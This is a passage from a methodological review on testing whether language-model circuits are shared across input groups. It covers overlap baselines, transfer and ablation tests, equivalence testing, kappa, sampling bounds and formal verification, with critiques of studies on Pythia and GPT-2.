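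Their other comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. They grouped connections by layer, component type and role, and compared the top ten groups in each model. The index was 0.163, compared with 0.126 under uniform random sampling ($p = 0.04$) and 0.155 under sampling in proportion to each model's own scores ($p = 0.32$), so the overlap was significant only against the uniform baseline. But if the models do rely on the same groups, their scores will reflect this and raise the weighted baseline too. Failing to beat that baseline is therefore not evidence that the models share nothing.

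When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on a single model, the top-ten sets overlapped by 0.78–0.80, only slightly above the sparse model's random baseline of 0.75–0.77. By the chance formula, that baseline is roughly what choosing ten groups out of 12 would give. Comparing the whole rankings was more informative, because agreement was 0.86–0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

The size of these effects is specific to Sheng and Fu's models, but the same problems can arise with two groups of inputs, because the researcher still has to rank the parts, cut the list somewhere and compare what is left. Both circuits come from one model, so the heads have the same numbers in each, and breaking ties in a fixed order will again favour the same heads. EAP-IG scores rarely tie exactly, but counts often do, such as the number of edges through a head or the number of bootstrap runs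 that include an edge. Researchers can avoid this bias by breaking ties at random many times and reporting the average and the spread.

### Reaching a verdict

A researcher can judge the observed overlap by placing it on a scale that runs from the overlap with an unrelated task up to the overlap between repeat extractions. In the example about names, repeat extractions gave 0.78 and the two groups gave 0.51. If circuits for an unrelated task on similar sentences overlap with the name circuits by 0.10, then 0.51 is 60% of the way up the scale. If they overlap by 0.45, then 0.51 is only 18% of the way up and is weak evidence that the two groups share anything beyond what unrelated tasks share. All three overlaps need to be reported with intervals.

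Even a high position on this scale is evidence only that two circuits share parts. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also measures how well one task's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on another task, because a circuit may support a task even if it shares few edges with that task's own circuit.

The steps below are in the order in which a researcher would take them.

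| Step | Likely mistake if the researcher skips it |
|---|---|
| Use one discovery method, one unit and one circuit size for both groups | Taking a difference in method or size for a difference in mechanism |
| Break ties at random, many times | Taking the numbering of heads for a shared mechanism |
| Report heads and MLP blocks separately | Taking a common MLP backbone for a circuit specific to the task |
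| Measure overlap between repeat extractions within each group | Taking sampling noise for a second circuit |
| Measure overlap with an unrelated task in a similar format | Counting parts that every task needs, or that only encode the template, as support for the claim |
| Draw random circuits matched by type, and by layer where possible | Taking the method's preference for certain parts for agreement between the groups |
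| Run each group's circuit on the other group | Concluding from few shared edges that the mechanisms differ, or from many that they are the same |

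## Testing whether a circuit works on the new inputs

Overlap measures how far two input groups engage the same parts of a model. To learn whether those parts do the same work, a researcher has to intervene while the model processes the new inputs. There are four main ways to do this, listed here from the easiest to the hardest to interpret:

1. Run the old group's circuit on the new inputs with everything else ablated, and run the new group's circuit on the old inputs.
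2. Ablate the old circuit on the new inputs, leave the rest of the model alone, and see whether the behaviour breaks.
3. Separate the edges that all the circuits share from the rest. Add one group's remaining edges to the shared core, and compare the gain on that group with the gain on the others.
4. Copy an internal state from a run on one group into a run on the other, and see whether it does the same job there.

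Bayat Makou and colleagues used the first, third and fourth approaches in their June 2026 study of word frequency. They also removed each circuit on its own group of inputs. Their results show what such tests can establish and where they go wrong.

### A copying task at four word frequencies

Each prompt in the study has 21 tokens: five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should then output the target, which only requires finding where the five words first appeared and copying the word that followed, so the rule is the same for any choice of words. The team counted how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training text and drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands. Within a band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. All the words were lowercase, and the bands had the same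 mix of word lengths. For a fifth condition, the control, the team drew words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

The team ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three independently sampled datasets for each condition and obtained 75 circuits. The four larger models copied correctly on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band. Pythia-70M copied correctly on only 30% of prompts in the rarest band and 67% in the most common, so its results are weaker evidence about a working mechanism.

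Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The gap in Jaccard index was between 0.013 and 0.032, and its confidence interval excluded zero in every model. In Pythia-1.4B, the average index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Word frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC selects, but even two datasets from the same band give quite different circuits.

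### Running each circuit on the other group

Averaged over all the bands, a circuit was only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on its own, but the two directions differed greatly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. On the rarer bands, the full model scored about 96%, and circuits found on those bands scored about 83%.

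This is the direction to test in the rare-name example, where the claimant wants to extend a circuit from common names to rare ones. The common-word circuits recovered about 74% of Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on rare words, so they would fail an 80% pass mark even on accuracy, a lenient metric. They recovered 85–93% in the other three larger models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. With one threshold for all bands, the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. This explanation is plausible because the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on their second task, where rare words did not consistently give larger circuits. Repeating the copying test with circuits of equal size would show whether the explanation is correct.

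Circuits should also be compared on the same test inputs. Pythia-1.4B's circuit for the rarest band scored 79.9% on its own band and 91.3% on the others because the other bands are easier. Its score on those bands should be compared with the scores of the circuits found on them, using the same prompts.

The result also depends heavily on whether the test is edge-level, which keeps only the selected edges, or component-level, which keeps every outgoing edge of the components where the selected edges start. The team ran both tests on the universal core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. Depending on the model, the core scored between 12% and 62% in the edge-level test and between 51% and 99% in the component-level test. The two scores for Pythia-1.4B differ by 85 points because its core is too sparse to work unless the test restores connections that ACDC had removed.

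A component-level test can pass on both groups of inputs without showing much about the selected edges. It still suits a claim about heads, but papers should also report the same test on random sets of heads, matched in size and layers, as a control. If the random sets also pass, the transfer result is not evidence that both groups rely on the selected heads in particular.

Both tests in this study kept or dropped an edge at all token positions together. If the model used the same edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, the transfer test would not have detected the difference. The team checked for this by estimating how much each shared edge matters at each position. The resulting profiles were less similar between frequency bands than within them, by a tiny but statistically significant 0.002–0.006 in cosine similarity.

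### Removing the circuit

Removing each circuit's edges while keeping all other edges reduced copying accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. For the other six, the model got one test prompt in 225 right. Each circuit is therefore necessary on its own band. A researcher who claims that new inputs use the same circuit should repeat the removal on those inputs. If the behaviour survives, the model has another route to the answer, and the claim that the new inputs depend on the old circuit is false.

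If the behaviour breaks, the result is harder to interpret, because the ablation may have caused damage unrelated to the circuit's job. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a clear case of this with the published circuits for IOI and Greater-Than. Replacing activations with values from a corrupted prompt did less damage when they did it throughout the model than when they did it only in the circuit, probably because a partly patched model receives contradictory signals from two prompts. They did not find this pattern with zero ablation.

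A removal test needs two comparisons. Researchers should also remove random circuits of the same size, to check that the damage is more than any similar cut would cause. They should also test the model on an unrelated task with similar text after removing the proposed circuit, to check that the model still works at all.

### Adding edges to a shared core

The third test measures whether the edges outside the core help one group more than the others. Let $\Delta_b$ be the gain in accuracy on band $b$ when the researcher adds that band's extra edges to the universal core, and let $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ be the gain on another band $b'$ from the same edges. With $n$ conditions, the transfer efficiency is

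$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b'\neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_b}.$$

Transfer efficiency is the gain from a band's extra edges on the other bands, divided by their gain on their own band. A value of 1 means that the edges help all bands equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone scored 12.4%. The extra edges added 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, so the transfer efficiency was $0.733/0.756 \approx 0.97$. The same number of random edges added one point.

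The table gives the gains in accuracy (as a fraction of prompts) under all three ablation baselines the team tried. In each pair, the first number is for the edges' own band and the second is the average for the other bands. The second column gives the transfer efficiency under resample ablation.

| Model | Transfer efficiency | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81% | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
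| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 94% | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

The efficiency rises with model size mostly because the core gets weaker, so the extra edges can add more. Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B have the same gap between own-band and other-band gains, 0.023, but their efficiencies are 81% and 97% respectively. Anyone who reports the efficiency ratio should also report the gap.

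Bayat Makou and colleagues seem to have calculated the own-band gain by adding all the circuit's edges outside the core, including those that it shares with up to three other conditions. They describe the added edges as band-specific, meaning that they appear in the circuit for only one condition. But in every model the own-band gain equals, to within 0.001, the full circuit's accuracy minus the core's. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the full circuit scored 0.879 and the core 0.124, a difference of 0.755.

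If so, the 81–97% measures how well whole circuits transfer, not whether edges unique to one band help the others. Other results in the paper suggest that those edges do very little anywhere. They score close to 0% alone, and only about 1% of them recur in all three datasets for their band. Edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The paper's main conclusion, that the structural differences between bands don't reflect specialised mechanisms, still holds after this correction and is arguably better supported.

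The results under other baselines are less reassuring than the paper suggests. With resample ablation, the edges helped their own band slightly more in all five models, by a statistically significant 0.016–0.029. The paper attributes this advantage to the ablation method because it disappears under zero ablation. However, in the three largest models the extra edges add almost nothing under zero ablation, so an advantage could not show up there. Only Pythia-160M allows a fair comparison, and in that model the advantage does disappear.

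Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.05–0.07, two to four times as large as under resampling. The team correctly reports that it was not significant, but the estimate was also noisier, so the lack of significance is not evidence that the advantage is absent.

### Swapping internal states

In the copying task, an interchange intervention inserts a state from a source prompt and succeeds if the output becomes that prompt's target word. Accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the intervention succeeds. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token position, with 100 prompt pairs for each pair of bands. At the best layer, accuracy was at least 0.94 in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Accuracy for pairs from different bands was within 0.004 of accuracy for pairs from the same band.

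These figures provide almost no evidence of a shared mechanism because of the layers at which the team measured them. In Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the best layer was the last one. These models compute the next word only from the last layer's output at the last position, so copying that state across also copies the prediction. The accuracy therefore has to equal the model's ordinary accuracy on the source prompts, however it reached its answers. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, only two layers remained after the swap. By then the state probably already holds the answer, so the test can show that the models store finished answers in the same format for rare and common words, but not that they find them in the same way.

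The team tried 14 token positions, and only the last had any effect at the chosen layer. In the first three layers, swaps never transferred the answer. Swaps are informative in the layers in between, where the model has computed something about the prompt but not yet the answer. For the Mary-and-John task, that could be the signal that marks the repeated name. In a good interchange test, researchers swap this signal between groups and predict a specific output that neither prompt would give by itself. The invented detector in the opening section, which marked a position on some sentences and a name on others, would fail such a test but pass a swap at the last layer.

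There is some evidence that the path to the answer differs for rarer words. In all five models, the provisional prediction read off after each layer settled later when the words were rarer. In Pythia-1.4B, it settled later for the rarest band of words than for the most common band by more than a quarter of the model's depth. This doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism is different, since the same heads could depend more on later layers when the words are rare, but none of the transfer tests revealed the delay.

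### Could the tests have found a difference?

A transfer test is useless if it always passes, so it needs a positive control, a case where two groups of inputs are known to use different mechanisms and the test should fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues built one by training ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what followed, as in the main task. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table of word pairs memorised in training.

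Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers broke the copying rule but not the memorised one, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The team therefore knew that these six models had two separate routes before finding any circuits. They then followed the same procedure as in the main study and got the results below.

| | Repeat datasets, same rule | Different rules |
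|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a transferred circuit | about 100% | 58% |

The accuracy compares the right answer with the one the other rule would give, so guessing would score about 50%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, compared with at least 0.81 between word frequencies.

This is a valuable check, and few studies of circuits include anything like it. But it shows only that the procedure detects two routes that run through different kinds of component. Most worrying cases would be subtler, such as a model that uses one route for most rare words and another for a few, or one whose two routes share every step but one. A graded control would help, in which the team mixes the two rules in known proportions, say 5%, 10% and 20% of prompts, and reports the smallest proportion that the transfer test detects. The original control also leaves the interchange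 result unsupported, because swapping the last layer's state between the two rules would transfer the answer even though the routes are different.

The team repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement, using prompts in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and "is" or "are". Across three bands with matched word lengths, transfer efficiency was 0.94–0.99, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeat circuits from the same band, so there was little structural difference to explain in this task. A circuit's advantage on its own band was 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only Pythia-410M's was significant after correction for multiple tests.

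The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from two simple tasks, one family of models and one way of varying the input. The team did not repeat the state swaps on the agreement task or test whether the bands differ in the features inside a component. For copying, the transfer results make it likely that rare and common words share most of the mechanism, but they don't establish that any other change to the input would affect the mechanism as little.

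### When "no difference found" supports "the same"

A test that finds no significant difference between two groups may simply have had too little data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, makes the point that only an equivalence test, or an interval used in the same way, can support a claim that an effect is negligible. The standard procedure is short:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter.
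2. Estimate the difference $d$ and its 90% confidence interval.
3. Declare the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

Requiring the 90% interval to lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$ amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference of $+\Delta$ or more and the other against $-\Delta$ or less. This is why the interval is 90% and not 95%. The burden of proof falls on the claim of sameness, which fails when little data makes the interval wide. In an ordinary test for a difference, having little data makes that claim look better.

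The choice of margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five percentage points because the differences that mattered in that study were 30–48 points, and it also reported the result for margins of three and seven. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) likewise recommends showing how the conclusion changes with the margin. For the rare-name claim, the margin might be the largest loss of faithfulness at which tests on common names would still be a useful guide to rare ones.

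A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can still make a useful but weaker claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data would have passed and calls it an exclusion bound. The data rule out differences at least that large, but nobody decided in advance that smaller ones don't matter.

The copying study set no equivalence margin, but its authors did publish a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Their test compared own-band and other-band accuracy in 15 pairs per model (five conditions and three datasets). It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3–2.6 points, depending on the model. These figures follow from the standard deviation of the paired differences, which was at most 3.9 points:

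$$(1.64 + 0.84)\times\frac{3.9}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points.}$$

The published 2.6 is slightly higher, as expected if the calculation allowed for the small sample. The paper warns that the figure is approximate because the 15 pairs share circuits and datasets and so are not independent.

The same numbers give a rough upper bound on the average own-band advantage. The standard error is at most about one point, and the largest observed advantage was 2.9 points, so the 90% interval reaches no higher than about 4.7. If the independence assumption holds, the study rules out an average advantage of five points in any of the models, but not an advantage of three points. This bound is more useful than the paper's conclusion of "no reliable evidence of functional specialization", and more accurate, because the paper's test did find a small advantage in every model.

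But the bound is on an average over all pairs of bands. When Pythia-1.4B's common-word circuits ran on rare words, they scored about 11 points below the circuits found on rare words. An equivalence test on the average would pass even though the one transfer a claimant cared about failed. The margin should therefore apply to the direction of transfer that the claim is about.

Shi and colleagues had earlier designed hypothesis tests for circuits, though for one fixed circuit and one group of inputs. Three of the tests are strict:

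- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality.* No edge in the circuit should matter as little as an edge on a randomly added path.

Two looser tests compare the circuit with random ones to see whether it is unusually faithful and whether removing it is unusually damaging. The team applied the tests to six published circuits. The two built into their models by hand met the strict criteria. Of the four discovered in trained models, one passed two of the strict tests, another passed one, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Still, the IOI circuit was more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

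Their equivalence test presumes that the circuit matches the full model, whereas a same-circuit claim should require evidence that it does. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts, and the circuit passes if the data fail to reject this. Suppose the true rate is 70%, which is outside the range that counts as equivalent. If the circuit scores higher on 14 of 20 prompts, the $p$-value is about 0.26 and it passes. If it scores higher on 140 of 200, the $p$-value is about 0.002 and it fails. Using fewer prompts therefore makes a circuit that isn't equivalent more likely to pass. The team acknowledges that it did not study how often its tests miss real differences. The test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

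### Do two circuits get the same prompts right?

Two circuits could have equal accuracy and still succeed on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for this and found that, in models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right in 78–93% of cases. That sounds high, but accurate circuits agree often by luck. If two circuits are each right on a share $a$ of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share

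$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

With $a = 0.9$, chance agreement is $0.81 + 0.01$, or 82%. The circuits in the four larger models had average accuracies of 92.2%, 96.4%, 93.1% and 87.9%, which give chance agreement of 86%, 93%, 87% and 79%. The range expected by chance, 79–93%, is practically the same as the range observed, so the raw agreement shows only that the circuits are accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the copying study, kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands.

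The largest challenge to the copying study's conclusion uses the same statistic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), the pre-registered sweep of IOI specifications in GPT-2 small, found that pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015. Mahale argues that the circuits would be functionally interchangeable if discovery methods merely picked different members of a family of equivalent circuits, and that a kappa this low shows they are not interchangeable.

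Kappa may not be able to support this argument. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, close to guessing between two names, and a circuit that guesses has a kappa near zero with any other circuit. A circuit that gets every prompt right has a kappa of exactly zero with any circuit that makes a mistake, because the observed and chance agreement are then equal. Kappa can only be informative between these extremes, but Mahale reports that it stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, so the extremes may not fully explain the low values.

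The other possibility is that many of the comparisons used different prompts. Mahale explains that the random seed determined which prompts each specification sampled. There were five seeds, so about four in five pairs of specifications had different seeds. If the right-or-wrong records came from those samples, most comparisons were between two circuits' answers to different prompts, and kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did.

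Something similar could explain the odd result in the copying study, where circuits from the same band had a lower kappa than circuits from different bands. Two circuits from the same band always come from different datasets, each with its own test prompts. Neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this, but anyone with the published code could check it quickly.

The two studies don't really conflict, because neither has good evidence about whether circuits agree on individual prompts. The copying study provides good evidence that circuits transfer on average, and Mahale provides good evidence that different methods select different edges and lead to different statements about the model. A fair test would run both circuits on identical prompts, use only circuits that work on their own group, and include enough hard prompts that accuracy is well below 100%. It would also compare graded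 outputs such as logit differences, which carry more information than whether an answer is right or wrong. In the copying study, the probability of the right answer under a transferred circuit correlated with its probability under the band's own circuit (0.37–0.77), though some of that correlation may only reflect that certain prompts are hard for every circuit.

Even a reliable kappa of zero would not rule out a shared algorithm. In the invented model with two copiers, one circuit keeps the first copier and the other keeps the second. The two circuits could well fail on different sentences because each lacks the copier the other keeps, even though the full model uses both copiers on every sentence.

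### Inputs that seem to use different mechanisms

Changing how common the words are did not change the copying rule. Other changes to the input may alter which strategies work, and the evidence for separate mechanisms is stronger for those changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI sentence. Its method, ACC++, starts from the heads that affect the answer and works backwards. For each head, it splits the output of every earlier component into the directions that the head's attention responds to. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head stops attending to the token being traced. The removed pieces become the edges of the circuit, so an edge records the content of a signal as well as its route. The method needs only one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

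In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order. The repeated name is either the second one mentioned ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") or the first ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the template. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoder features to report subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small.

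Both of GPT-2 small's clusters use the same Name Mover Head, head 9 in layer 9 (counting both from zero), but the head receives very different signals in each. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and the Name Mover attends to the name with that signal. This cannot work in the sentence about Justin and Daniel, where the second name is the wrong answer. There, the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

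A transfer test might well miss this difference. If the same edges carry different signals in the two kinds of sentence, a circuit found on one kind will include the edges the other needs, so it will pass. Swapping the signals would be a better test. Inserting the "second item" signal at the second name in the Justin-and-Daniel sentence should make the Name Mover switch to "Daniel". If it doesn't switch, the proposed difference in mechanism is probably wrong.

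Franco's team has not published such a test. Its clusters are based on the Jaccard index between circuits, which the copying study showed to be weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and in GPT-2 small only 63% of the signals had a description that fitted them better than random text. The team calls the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive. Still, its case is stronger than one based on overlap alone, because the team identifies a particular signal and explains why it would help with only one order of names.

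The same method gave a mixed result across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. IOI circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the circuits for a Spanish and an English sentence with the same order were more alike than those for two English sentences with different orders. The languages shared attention heads, but some of the signals between those heads were specific to one language, so a claim that the model uses "the same circuit" in English and Spanish would be partly wrong.

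Identical output doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied loops in which language models keep repeating a phrase. They collected ordinary sentences that led Pythia-1.4B into a loop, then gave the model a new prompt consisting only of the looping phrase written twice. The model generated the same text from both prompts, so they could directly compare its internal computations.

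After ordinary text, the model was confident in the repeated words almost from the start, but after the bare phrase its confidence began low and rose sharply around the second repetition. Two attention heads favoured the loop in both cases, a third did so only after ordinary text, and a fourth only after the bare phrase. When the researchers made the model choose its words with some randomness, and the prompt already held several repetitions, loops from the bare phrase mostly kept their exact wording, while loops from ordinary text tended to drift into repeating something else.

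This suggests at least partly separate mechanisms, with a shared component that seems to become active once the text contains enough repetition to copy. But the evidence is mostly observational. Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution by converting its output into word probabilities. They did not ablate heads or run one case's circuit on the other. In Pythia-70M, the same two heads dominated in both cases, so the separation may depend on the model. Ablating the head that is active only after ordinary text would help test whether the mechanisms are separate. If they are, loops after ordinary text should weaken, while loops from the bare phrase should continue.

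## How far the claim reaches beyond the inputs tested

A same-circuit claim is useful because it covers more than the few thousand prompts that researchers can run through a circuit. Researchers can test a random sample of prompts to put an upper bound on how often the circuit fails on similar inputs. They can also search for failures, which can refute the claim but never confirm it. A mathematical proof covers every input in a region, but so far researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks.

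### What a random sample can bound

A sampling bound needs a definition of failure for a single input. In the rare-name example, the circuit might fail on a sentence if it prefers a different name from the full model. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent sentences is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the data leave open:

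$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 300$, the formula gives 0.0099. A researcher who tests 300 sentences and finds no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the circuit fails on less than 1% of such sentences. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent, but sentences from the same template aren't always. If failure depends only on the template, 300 sentences from 15 templates count as 15 observations. The bound is then about 18%, assuming the templates are a random sample from a larger set. The bound also applies only to the source of the sample, so testing sentences from a generator with 15 templates provides no bound for sentences in emails.

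The same reasoning works for graded scores such as KL divergence, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). With 95% confidence, the largest divergence among 300 independent prompts is at least as high as the 99th percentile for the whole source. Higher percentiles require many more prompts. They calculated that a fairly tight bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, requires 31,236 prompts. No sample can bound the worst case without further assumptions.

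A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. Zhang and colleagues found 884 model errors in 100,000 IOI prompts. A sample of 300 prompts would contain two or three such errors on average, and about 7% of such samples would contain none. To establish the 1% limit for the model's errors, a study would need to collect 300 of them, which takes about 34,000 prompts.

### Looking for inputs where the circuit fails

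*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* tests the published circuits for IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than. For each task, it pairs each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, runs the circuit on all one million pairs with resample ablation, and measures the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. It then examines the pairs with the highest divergence instead of the average. In the "matched" rows below, the corrupted prompt must keep details of the clean prompt, such as its place and object, while the "any" rows have no such restriction.

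| Task | Corrupted prompt | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The matched IOI results are the clearest example of a circuit that does tolerably on average but badly on some prompts. In one of the worst prompts, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the unfinished last sentence is "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 small correctly ranks "Stephen" above "Jacob", but the circuit outputs "Jacob" with high confidence. (The published list of the worst matched pairs starts at a divergence of 7.07 rather than the 8.83 in the summary figures, so the two probably come from different runs.) The Greater-Than circuit did much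 better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases with arbitrary corrupted prompts.

With arbitrary corrupted prompts, the IOI circuit does badly even on average, and its failures look different. It often outputs "them", which naturally completes a corrupted prompt such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The ablated parts are probably passing on the answer to the corrupted prompt. These failures matter if the claim is supposed to hold under resampling from any prompt, but they aren't evidence of a rare blind spot.

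Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the IOI circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Eight of the ten worst matched pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, but four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball. The dataset has only eight objects, so it can't really separate the effect of romance from that of other differences between the objects.

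Later work by Zhang and colleagues supports the broader idea that the object matters. They added 63 combinations of head and token position to the published IOI circuit and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. The expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the errors. For the 137 newly reproduced errors, the team replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack", which restored the right name in 107 cases. The full model therefore uses information about the object that the published circuit leaves out, although nobody knows which property of the object it responds to.

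One clear failure refutes a claim about every input in a group. If a search finds none, a more thorough search still might. The million pairs were also drawn at random from fixed templates, so they could not expose failures on other wordings. A more thorough search would change the wording or concentrate on prompts where the model barely prefers one answer. Prompts chosen this way are not random, so researchers should leave them out of the sample used to calculate a $3/n$ bound. If the search leads researchers to exclude kisses from the claim, they need a fresh sample to test the narrower claim.

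### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to the full model on infinitely many inputs at once. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, with every component outside the circuit held at fixed values $\alpha$. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount in each pixel. The circuit is input-robust with tolerance $\delta$ if

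$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=\alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

To check this, the team joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then run a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output, to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for every input in the region. The discovery algorithm starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the rest still matches.

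The experiments used small image networks. The circuits were made up of neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images). For comparison, the team also ran the algorithm with an ordinary check on sampled inputs instead of a proof.

| Dataset | Mean size, sampled check | Mean size, proof | Sampled-check circuits that were robust | Mean time, sampled check | Mean time, proof |
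|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

More than half of the circuits that passed the sampled check were not robust throughout the region. Circuits found by proof are robust there by construction, and they are only slightly larger. The proofs cover only zero ablation. In a separate experiment, Hadad and colleagues certified circuits against every replacement value the network could produce on a region of inputs. Only 33–63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met that standard.

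Language models are too large to verify this way for now, partly because of the computation required. The basic algorithm must attempt a proof for every component, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. Verifiers can compute exact answers for networks made of piecewise linear functions, but attention isn't piecewise linear, so they would have to rely on looser bounds. The paper acknowledges that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

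Text raises a further problem that faster verifiers won't solve. Nearly every point close to an image is another image that someone might see. The points close to a word's internal representation mostly correspond to no word at all, and the sentence with a different name may lie far away. A proof for a small region around one prompt could therefore leave out every other prompt that the claimant cares about. (The certificates from Anani and colleagues don't fill this gap, since they cover edits to the discovery dataset and not new inputs.)

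For text from a fixed set of templates, a simpler proof is to run every possible input. Forty names, 15 templates, eight objects and eight places give $40 \times 39 \times 15 \times 8 \times 8 \approx 1.5$ million sentences. That is feasible for GPT-2 small, since *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* covers a million pairs per task. The result covers all of those sentences under one ablation baseline, so it needs no confidence level.

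### Does a shared circuit predict shared behaviour?

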